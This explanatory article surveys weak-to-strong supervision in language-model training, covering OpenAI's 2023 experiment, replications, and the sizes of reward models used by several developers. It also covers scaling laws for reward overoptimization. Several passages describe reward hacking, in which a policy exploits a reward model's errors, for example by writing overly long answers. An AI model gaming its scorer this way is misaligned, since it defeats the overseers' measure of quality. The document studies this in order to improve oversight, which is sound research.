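# Weaker models training stronger ones in published language-model pipelines

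## What does it mean for a weaker model to train a stronger one?

Large language models learn mostly from human writing, but they also learn from other models, which are often weaker than the one being trained. A small model may score a large model's answers or choose its training documents, and an older model may write training text for its successor. Weak-to-strong supervision is the general name for any training in which the teacher is weaker than the student. The teacher is the model that supplies labels, scores, selections or text, and the student is the model that learns from them.

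Weak-to-strong supervision is a practice, and a technical report can establish that a developer followed it. The similar term "weak-to-strong generalization", which OpenAI researchers introduced in December 2023, has a narrower meaning. It refers to the finding that a strong student can outperform the weak teacher whose labels it learned from. Many pipelines use weak-to-strong supervision without anyone having measured whether the student outperforms its teacher.

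### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI has published every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), during which the model only predicts the next token. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to favour mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion more, depending on its size, chosen to accustom it to long documents.

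Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers and learns the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. According to Lambert, it mainly affects style, with a smaller gain in ability. The most common preference tuning method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs.

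Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, writes its own answers; something scores them; and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Sometimes the scorer is a program that checks a sum or runs a piece of code. Where no program can do the checking, developers use a reward model, a second network whose output is a single number. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to build one: take a pretrained language model, feed it the request and the answer, and convert its internal representation of the last token into a score with one linear layer. People compare pairs of answers, and training fits the scores to their choices through the formula

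probability that A beats B = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Once the reward model fits the human choices, it can score new answers without anyone reading them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Pretraining takes up most of the training time. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training.

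### Four jobs for a weaker model

A weaker model can be used at any of these stages. It can score answers, as a reward model does during reinforcement learning. It can select data, as when a quality classifier (a small model that scores documents) filters web pages for pretraining. Xiao and Zhu describe another selection method, in which a small language model screens out sequences to which it assigns a low probability. A weaker model can also label data, for instance by marking which of two answers is better before preference tuning, or write data, such as the example answers for supervised finetuning.

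The teacher's mistakes affect the student differently depending on the teacher's job. A student that imitates written answers learns them token by token, including the errors. A student trained with a reward model writes its own answers, and the reward model only has to rank them, which is often easier than writing a good one. OpenAI's experiment used labels, so it is only indirect evidence about small reward models or small classifiers.

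### Three meanings of "weaker"

"Weaker" can mean that a model has fewer parameters, scores lower on benchmarks, or belongs to an earlier generation. These usually go together, but they can come apart. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think with its predecessor, OLMo 2, and with the Swiss model Apertus, among others:

| Model | Parameters | MATH (competition problems) | PopQA (factual recall) |
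|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 32 billion | 49.2 | 37.2 |
| Apertus Instruct | 70 billion | 36.2 | 33.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32 billion | 96.2 | 30.9 |

Any claim that a weaker model trained a stronger one needs to include the measure used, because different measures can rank the same two models differently. If OLMo 2 wrote training text for Olmo 3.1 Think, the teacher would be weaker by generation and in mathematics, equal in size, and stronger on PopQA. Apertus has more than twice the parameters of Olmo 3.1 Think but little more than a third of its MATH score. Olmo 3.1 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, which probably accounts for much of the difference in mathematics.

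Some related practices fall outside the definition. In ordinary distillation, a large model teaches a small one, so the teacher is the stronger model. When a model trains on its own output, the teacher and student are equally strong. A program that compares answers with known solutions is not a model, so reinforcement learning that relies only on such checks has no weak teacher. Small models also help large ones without training them, as in the cascade that Xiao and Zhu mention, where a small model handles the easy requests and passes the rest to a large one.

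### The OpenAI experiment of 2023

RLHF depends on people who can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when they can't. If a future model produces a million lines of complicated code, for example, human reviewers will not be able to judge reliably whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Superhuman models were not available to study, so the paper uses a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one to stand in for the superhuman system.

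Each test involves three models:

1. The weak teacher is a small pretrained model, which the team finetuned on correct answers and then ran on fresh examples. Its predictions on those examples, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
2. The strong student is a large pretrained model that learns the task from the weak labels alone.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, finetuned on correct answers. It approximates the best that the large model can do.

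All the language models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" teacher is therefore a small model from that family, not the 2019 GPT-2.

The experiments used three kinds of tasks. Burns and colleagues converted 22 language datasets, on topics such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so that guessing scores 50%. In the chess puzzles, the model read the moves of a game and gave the best next move; the teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000. In the reward-modelling task, which used OpenAI's own ChatGPT data, the model read a conversation and two possible replies and predicted which reply a human preferred.

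In the reward-modeling task, the weak teacher supplied labels for training a stronger reward model, and the team measured the stronger model's accuracy. They did not train a policy against that reward model or test using a small reward model to train a large policy.

### Performance gap recovered

To put results from different tasks on one scale, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

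PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has covered 12 of the 20 points between its teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. A student that falls below its teacher gets a negative number, but the version of the formula in Xiao and Zhu's textbook stops at 0, so it doesn't show how far the student fell.

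Because PGR is a ratio, a higher value doesn't always mean a better student. In a side experiment, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach two newer vision models. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%. The same caution applies wherever PGR is used as a measure, including in later work at Anthropic.

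### What the experiment found

On the language tasks, the students beat their teachers in almost every case. Burns and colleagues say in their summary that plain finetuning of GPT-4 on GPT-2-level labels typically recovered about half of the performance gap, although they put the median for their smallest teacher at about 25%.

Results on chess were less consistent. PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers, and some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without finetuning. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the gap between the two models was fairly small. Reward modelling is the closest of the three task families to a commercial training pipeline, and it gave the worst results.

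The team then looked for better methods. Plain finetuning has an obvious flaw: it pushes the student to copy the teacher's errors along with everything else. The auxiliary confidence loss counters this with a second term in the training objective:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student's prediction, teacher's label) + α · CE(student's prediction, the same prediction rounded to 0 or 1)

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a predicted probability fits a target. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold adjusts so that half of each batch rounds to 1.

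The formula trains the student on a blend of the teacher's prediction and the student's own rounded prediction. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so at α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain finetuning would pull the student towards 0.3, but the blended target lets it keep disagreeing with the teacher.

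With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is the basis for the headline result that a GPT-2-level teacher brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), puts the outcome a little lower, "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for small students and suits only classification with few classes, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

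In chess, Burns and colleagues got better results with bootstrapping, in which the small model taught a somewhat larger one, which then taught a still larger one. Bootstrapping did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first finetuned the student to generate the conversations and replies, without the human preferences, and PGR rose by 10 to 20 points. They called all of these methods proofs of concept and did not recommend them for practical use. Nvidia later used a loop related to bootstrapping for its Nemotron-4 340B model, and *Trust Functions* (2026) combines a similar chain of models with a filter that predicts which weak labels are correct.

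### EleutherAI's replication

OpenAI ran its language experiments on private models, and in 2024 the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated them with open ones. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many. The team tested the pair on 25 datasets, most of them from OpenAI's list, and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. The student beat its teacher on all of the other 21.

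Attempts to widen the margin mostly failed. The team twice had the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, and saw no consistent gain. They also trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations and dropped the examples where these disagreed most with the weak labels, but this gave worse results than keeping all the data. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a paired t-test gave p = 0.135, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

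This does not contradict the jump to 80%, because OpenAI's own curves show little benefit from the confidence loss at model sizes like those EleutherAI used. The loss made a large difference only when the gap between the weak and strong models was much wider. The open replication therefore supports the basic effect but does not test the 80% figure. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that plain finetuning may already draw out nearly all of the student's latent knowledge of these tasks.

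### Why a student can outperform its teacher

That suspicion rests on Burns and colleagues' explanation of the phenomenon, which is elicitation. A large pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks. If it can write complicated code, it should also contain some representation of whether code follows the user's instructions. Weak labels then need only indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task requires, and labels that are right most of the time can do that.

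Several of the team's observations fit this account. Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, although training pushed them all to agree. Before finetuning, a linear classifier trained with correct answers on the base model's activations reached 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. In a synthetic test with two equally accurate sets of weak labels, the student was much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random flips, but hardly improved on them when the errors came from a simpler model that it could reproduce exactly.

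Too much training can therefore hurt. With unlimited data, the student would learn to copy its teacher perfectly, and PGR would fall to zero. In the reward-modelling runs with large gaps between teacher and student, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR in those runs and about 15 on the language tasks, but identifying that point requires the correct answers.

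The experiment may also have made elicitation too easy. GPT-4's pretraining text very likely contained human-written answers to questions much like those in the language datasets. Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining text would contain no such examples of superhuman abilities, which might make those abilities harder to elicit.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, where a correct answer can hardly have come from the teacher. But it also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which Goel and colleagues interpret as knowledge passing from teacher to student. Some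 of that could be ordinary variation between two finetuning runs of the same large model. Still, they found larger gains where teacher and student made different mistakes, which elicitation alone would not obviously predict. "Weaker" is also relative here, because before any finetuning the large students averaged 75.1%, about four points below the small teachers, which had already trained on the tasks.

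Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied how much pretraining the student had received. They took 154 snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, froze each one, and trained a linear layer on top using preference labels from a teacher of about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the teacher. Later ones beat it, and performance then levelled off. Because the network was frozen, any ability the student had beyond its teacher's must have come from pretraining. This strongly supports elicitation for judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the only two tasks in the study.

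Theorists have not settled whether the student needs this head start. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the effect to features latent in the strong model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) instead considers a teacher and a student of the same kind, where a limited supply of labelled examples prevents the student from reproducing its teacher exactly.

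## How often is the reward model smaller than the model it trains?

A reward model smaller than the policy it trains is an established option in published pipelines, but not a universal one. In 2022 OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and in 2025 the Swiss Apertus project trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter one. But Meta built its Llama 2 reward models from its chat models, Google gave Gemma 2 a reward model roughly ten times larger than the policy, and DeepSeek had its V4 models grade their own answers. Five developers are too few to estimate a rate for the industry.

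### How rankings become a reward

A reward model affects the policy only through its scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the usual way of producing and using them. OpenAI first finetuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst.

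A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model learns from each pair through the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

This turns the Bradley–Terry model, a sigmoid formula for paired comparisons, into a training objective. When the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. When it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart about seven times as hard.

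The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data when OpenAI treated every pair as a separate example, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Treating all the pairs for a prompt as one example fixed this and reduced computation, since the model could score nine answers once each and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by contractors averaged 0.

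In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy answers a third set of about 31,000 prompts, which carry no human labels at all. To learn from the reward model's scores, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point:

reward = score − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

OpenAI set β to 0.02. If the policy makes every token of a 200-token answer 28% more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm of the answer's probability ratio is about 50, and the penalty subtracts about one point from the reward model's score.

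Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, so its score rises but its answers don't improve. This is called reward hacking. Google used another safeguard for its first Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) reports that the reward function was trained on human preference pairs, while a separate high-capacity model compared the policy's answers with those of baseline models.

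### InstructGPT's 6B reward model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6B reward model. The reward model was almost five times the size of the smallest policy and one twenty-ninth the size of the largest.

PPO also needs a value model, which predicts from a partial answer how the finished answer will score. If the value model predicts 0.4 and the answer scores 1.0, the algorithm credits the policy with the extra 0.6. InstructGPT's value model began as a copy of the reward model, so it also had 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the policy.

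The first reason for keeping the reward and value models small was to save computing resources. PPO runs four networks at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value model. At 175 billion parameters each, they would total 700 billion. With a 6B reward model and a 6B value model, the total is 362 billion.

The second reason was that a 175B reward model was less stable to train, which made it a worse starting point for the value model, although it had the potential to fit human preferences better. OpenAI also wanted to compare policies of different sizes, which is easier when they all share one reward model.

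OpenAI reports in the paper's appendix that the small reward model did not produce a worse policy. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models", though OpenAI gives no figures for this. In the main text, it reports that people preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Those margins include the effect of finetuning on human-written answers, so they do not isolate the reward model's contribution.

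A plausible reason 6 billion parameters were enough is that a model of that size predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

A reward model could score higher than the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with each other. If every contractor had the same independent chance of siding with the majority on each pair, that rate would imply a chance of about 84%, and a reward model that always predicted the majority view would score the same. This fits OpenAI's observation that the larger reward models had room to improve.

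OpenAI also used reward-model scores to choose its final supervised models from among its training runs, after finding that the scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. A 6B model was thus used to help select the finetuned versions of a 175B model.

The value model is a weaker case of weak-to-strong supervision than the reward model, because it only estimates the expected score against which the algorithm compares the reward model's score for each answer. A poor value model mostly makes learning noisier. Some newer pipelines do without one. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates several answers to the same prompt and the algorithm uses their average score as the expected score.

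### The argument for a reward model as capable as the policy

Meta took a different view in *Llama 2* (2023), a year after InstructGPT. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. It argued that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations.

The worry is presumably that training will reward a confident guess as much as a fact. Suppose the policy has learned the date of an obscure treaty and the reward model hasn't. The reward model can't distinguish the correct date from an invented one, so it will score both answers on tone and confidence.

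Meta offers this as a rationale, not an experimental result, and InstructGPT is only a partial test of it. The InstructGPT models made up facts less often than GPT-3, but this was measured on tasks such as summarization, where the prompt already contains the facts and the reward model can check the answer against them. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is closer to Meta's concern. The InstructGPT models did slightly better on it than GPT-3 at every size except 1.3B, the only size where the reward model was larger than the policy. If gaps in the 6B reward model's knowledge harmed the 175B policy, the harm was smaller than the other benefits of training.

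The largest Llama 2 reward model had 70 billion parameters, as did the largest chat model. Meta found that larger reward models were more accurate, and it used the best one available at the time to score the 70B chat model's answers, so the two models were probably the same size. The smaller chat models then learned to imitate answers that the 70B model had written and the reward model had selected, so they learned from a larger chat model and probably a larger reward model.

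Google's Gemma 2 policies have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the reward model as "an order of magnitude" larger than the policy, which would be about 270 billion parameters for the 27B model. It doesn't give an exact size or a reason. Most of the example answers for supervised finetuning also came from a larger model, so Google may have used the large models it already had to train smaller ones for release.

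Nvidia also came to prefer large reward models after finding, in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), that a 72B reward model trained a 7B policy better than smaller ones did. Controlled comparisons like this are needed to show which losses come from using a small reward model and how large they are. Using a reward model larger than the policy costs more when the policy has 175B parameters than when it has 7B.

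### Apertus and DeepSeek-V4

The first Apertus release is the clearest recent case of a small reward model. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained policies of 8 and 70 billion parameters with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They note that it ranked highly on reward-model benchmarks in the summer of 2025, but they make no argument about its size.

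The reward model scored every answer before this stage began, whereas InstructGPT's scored new answers as the policy changed during training. The policy had written ten answers to each prompt, and other language models had written more. The training algorithm, quantile reward policy optimization, then replaced each answer's score with a rank, which is the share of the policy's ten answers whose scores it equals or beats. An answer that equals or beats eight of them gets 0.8.

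A small reward model is probably safer to use when the policy trains on a fixed set of answers, as the Apertus policy did. A policy that keeps generating new answers can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy falls quickly when the policy's answers change, so it collected new human comparisons every week.

For politically or morally contested prompts, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a general language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, as the judge. It read the project's eleven-article charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The final score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen3-32B gave each one. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs.

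Both scorers were smaller than the 70B policy but close to it in ability. On the six language-understanding benchmarks that Hernández-Cano and colleagues average, the 70B Apertus base model scored 67.5 and Qwen3-32B scored 67.8. Llama 3.1 8B, which the reward model was built on, scored 65.4, about two points below Apertus with roughly a ninth of the parameters.

The next release, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), used two judges of very different sizes. The first round of DPO for the 70B policy used a fixed dataset of answers written by 24 models, which ranged from half a billion to 675 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B rated the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair.

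A second round was online, meaning the policy wrote new answers as it learned. To speed up training, the team switched to the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B and used it to rate only helpfulness. In the team's tests, the smaller judge did as well as or better than the larger one on outside preference benchmarks, and the four ratings were so highly correlated that dropping three made little difference.

The same judge took up a larger share of the hardware when the policy being trained was smaller. Training the 70B policy online took 144 computing nodes, and the judge ran on 16 of them, or a ninth. Training the 8B policy took 24 nodes, and the judge used 8, or a third.

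Qwen3.6-27B also acted as a critic in a final stage, where it read an answer alongside the charter and suggested improvements. The policy then learned to assign its original answer the probabilities it would have assigned with the suggestions in its context. The released 70B model was trained without this stage because the stage seemed to harm performance in mathematics. The team later traced the harm to a faulty tokenizer setting. Once this was corrected, the stage raised the 70B model's charter alignment by 2.4%.

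Qwen3.6-27B has well under half the parameters of the 70B policy, but it may well be the stronger model at most tasks, so calling it a weak teacher without qualification would be misleading. It is a newer design, and the same project used it to write mathematical reasoning for the policy to imitate.

DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself serves as a generative reward model for tasks that a program can't check. It reasons in text about an answer, guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria), before scoring it. Reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says the model's reasoning ability then carries over into its judgements, which makes the scores more robust and reduces the need for human annotation. Because the teacher and student are the same model, this isn't weak-to-strong supervision.

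The table compares these choices. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both their total parameter count and the number used per token.

| Policy | Reward model or judge | Policy size ÷ scorer size | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B | 6B | 29 | Cost; unstable training at 175B; easier comparisons |
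| InstructGPT 1.3B | 6B | 0.2 | Same reward model for every size |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Built from chat checkpoints, up to 70B | Probably 1 | Shared knowledge |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | "An order of magnitude" larger | About 0.1 | Not disclosed |
| Apertus 70B, ordinary prompts | Skywork, 8B | 9 | High benchmark rank |
| Apertus 70B, contested prompts | Qwen3-32B | 2.2 | Not disclosed |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, fixed data | Qwen3-235B (22B active) | 0.3 (3.2 by active parameters) | Not disclosed |
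| Apertus 1.5 70B, online | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.6 | Speed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6T (49B active) | The policy itself | 1 | More robust scores; fewer annotations |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B (13B active) | The policy itself | 1 | More robust scores; fewer annotations |

The 175B InstructGPT is the only clear example of a model trained with a weaker reward model. Its reward model was smaller and came from the same GPT-3 family, so it was also less capable. In the Apertus projects, the smaller model was the more capable one.

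### Is the human the real supervisor?

InstructGPT's 6B reward model was trained on human rankings, so one could say the contractors supervised the policy and the reward model only reproduced their judgement. The accuracy figures give this some support, since the model's predictions matched contractors' rankings about as often as contractors agreed with each other.

Llama 2 also shows that predicting what particular people will prefer depends partly on having seen their choices, which general ability does not replace. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons and tested its reward models against GPT-4, which was given the same pairs and simply told to choose the better answer. On the helpfulness comparisons, Meta's own helpfulness model agreed with the company's annotators 63.2% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 58.6% of the time. The test favoured Meta's model, which had learned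 from the same kind of annotations.

InstructGPT's contractors never saw most of what its policy learned from. The reward model alone scored the 256,000 answers used in reinforcement learning. It had to predict the contractors' preferences on text they had not read, and the policy learned from any mistakes it made. Llama 2's figures suggest how often such mistakes could happen. Its helpfulness reward model picked the answer annotators preferred 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they saw hardly any difference.

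If learning from good labels disqualified a model as a teacher, the experiments of Burns and colleagues would not count as weak-to-strong supervision either, because their weak teachers trained on correct answers before labelling new examples. With InstructGPT, it seems fairest to say that people set the standard and a small model applied it, imperfectly, at a scale people could not have managed.

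People are less and less involved in the individual verdicts of recent judges. The Skywork reward model learned from 26 million preference pairs that humans and AI systems curated together. For contested topics, the human contribution to Apertus was a charter of principles. Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow these principles, and agreement averaged 97.3% among respondents who took a side.

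That survey tested the principles but not how Qwen3-32B applied them. To check the scores, the researchers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse, then checked whether its ratings fell accordingly. This shows that the judge can recognise flaws it introduced itself, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge would agree with a Swiss resident about a real answer.

The Apertus 1.5 team took the prompts from an existing preference dataset, discarded its answers and preference labels, and used scores from Qwen3-235B to create 245,898 new pairs. Human preferences presumably shaped Qwen's own training, but nobody at the Apertus project compared the answers by hand to create the pairs. It is therefore a stretch to say that the judge represents stored human judgement, although that description is reasonable for InstructGPT's reward model.

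### Programs that check answers

For some tasks, the newer pipelines need no judge. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Apertus 1.5*, every reward came from programs that checked or ran the policy's output. One compared mathematical answers with known solutions, and others ran code against test cases or checked instructions such as a required format. The stage used 349,300 prompts, including 100,000 in mathematics and 80,000 in instruction following. DeepSeek-V4 also uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

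DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), makes a stronger claim for this approach. It attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to making tasks and practice environments more numerous, varied and verifiable, with no new training algorithm. The report doesn't separate the effects of these three changes, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from replacing judgement with checking.

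The Apertus 1.5 team compared the two by starting from the same 8B model and measuring how well it followed instructions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and Multi-IF extends these tests to longer conversations.

| Training after supervised finetuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Programs that check answers | 85.8 | 83.0 |
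| Online DPO with a judge | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Both | 89.6 | 84.5 |

The judge rated helpfulness and ran no constraint checks, yet it did as well as the checking programs on IFEval and nearly as well on Multi-IF. Using both beat using either alone. The judge had 27 billion parameters and this policy had 8 billion, so the comparison is not evidence about weak judges, but it suggests that a judge can still help where programs can check the output.

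For the 70B policy, the judges made the most difference on what the programs could not check. After reinforcement learning with checked answers, its responses averaged 253 tokens, and it scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat responses. The two rounds of DPO raised those figures to 495 tokens and 59.4, and changed both instruction-following scores by no more than a point. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect a bias common to language-model judges, since one judge was used to train the policy and another to grade it.

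Much of what people ask for is open-ended. When OpenAI's contractors sorted the InstructGPT prompts in 2022, about 57% were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. In the Apertus 1.5 and DeepSeek-V4 pipelines, checking programs now score answers in mathematics and code, but a model still scores responses to open-ended requests.

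## What is lost when the reward model is small?

A small reward model mainly limits how far training can move the policy from its starting point before the answers get worse. In controlled experiments, it usually lowers benchmark scores by a few points or less. In one experiment from 2026, a judge less than half the size of the policy gave the best result of the five tested. Much of the other evidence doesn't quite fit the question because the smallest reward model tested was as large as the policy.

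### Small verifiers and large generators

A few months before InstructGPT, OpenAI compared the two arrangements in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The team finetuned GPT-3 models as generators to solve grade-school problems and trained separate verifiers to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For the verifier's training data, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem. The team labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so bad reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct. At test time the generator again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one.

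Cobbe and colleagues worked mostly with models of 6 and 175 billion parameters. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. With a 6B verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 generated solutions per problem, then fell, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

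The ordering may not hold for much smaller models. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports that enlarging the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 7.2% on the same kind of problem, while enlarging the generator by the same amount added 5.1%. In both studies the verifier only selected among finished answers, and the generator was not trained on those selections. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a small reward model, because training keeps shifting the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly.

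### How far a policy can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens under that pressure. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model in place of human labellers to provide the "gold" score and label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then trained a 1.2B policy against each one.

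The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small reward model's own score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The KL divergence is the log-ratio in the PPO penalty, averaged over the trained policy's answers. The coefficient α sets how fast true quality improves early on, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

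Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd. Take α = 1, with two values of β chosen for illustration:

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at d = 3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Distance at the peak | 20.1 | 10.3 |
| Gold score at the peak | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Gold score at d = 20.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Raising β by a fifth halves the useful distance and lowers the peak by almost 40%, but the two curves are hard to tell apart early in training.

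Gao and colleagues found that α stayed the same regardless of the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small reward model therefore improves the policy about as much as a large one at first, but stops improving it sooner. This might explain why 6B reward models did as well as larger ones in OpenAI's preliminary InstructGPT experiments, since the runs may have ended before the difference showed.

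Answer length is an example of how the failure happens. If longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data, and the pattern no longer holds at those lengths. The team had seen optimised policies do this in other InstructGPT experiments.

Against a reward model of just 12 million parameters, a 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B policy, having started from a higher score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the gold score and the reward model's score was also almost the same. A policy 500 times the size of its reward model was therefore no more prone to over-optimisation than one 100 times the size. Two policy sizes are thin evidence, but the result suggests that the reward model's own quality matters more than its size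 relative to the policy.

Developers can also improve that quality without using a larger reward model. More comparisons helped reward models of every size once they had about 2,000, and weak evidence suggested that two reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data. Replacing the reward model during training should help as well. If a developer trains a new one for each of k equal stages, and α and β stay the same, the formula predicts an extra βd ln k. In the example with β = 0.30, a single replacement halfway to d = 10.3 would add 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.9 separating the two peaks. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. Meta followed the same logic when it collected new comparisons each week for Llama 2.

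In these runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping and produced no measurable gain in gold score at a given KL distance, though this result may depend on the training settings. A more basic limitation is that the gold model was a 6B model related to the models under test, so the runs would not have revealed any mistake that all of them shared with it.

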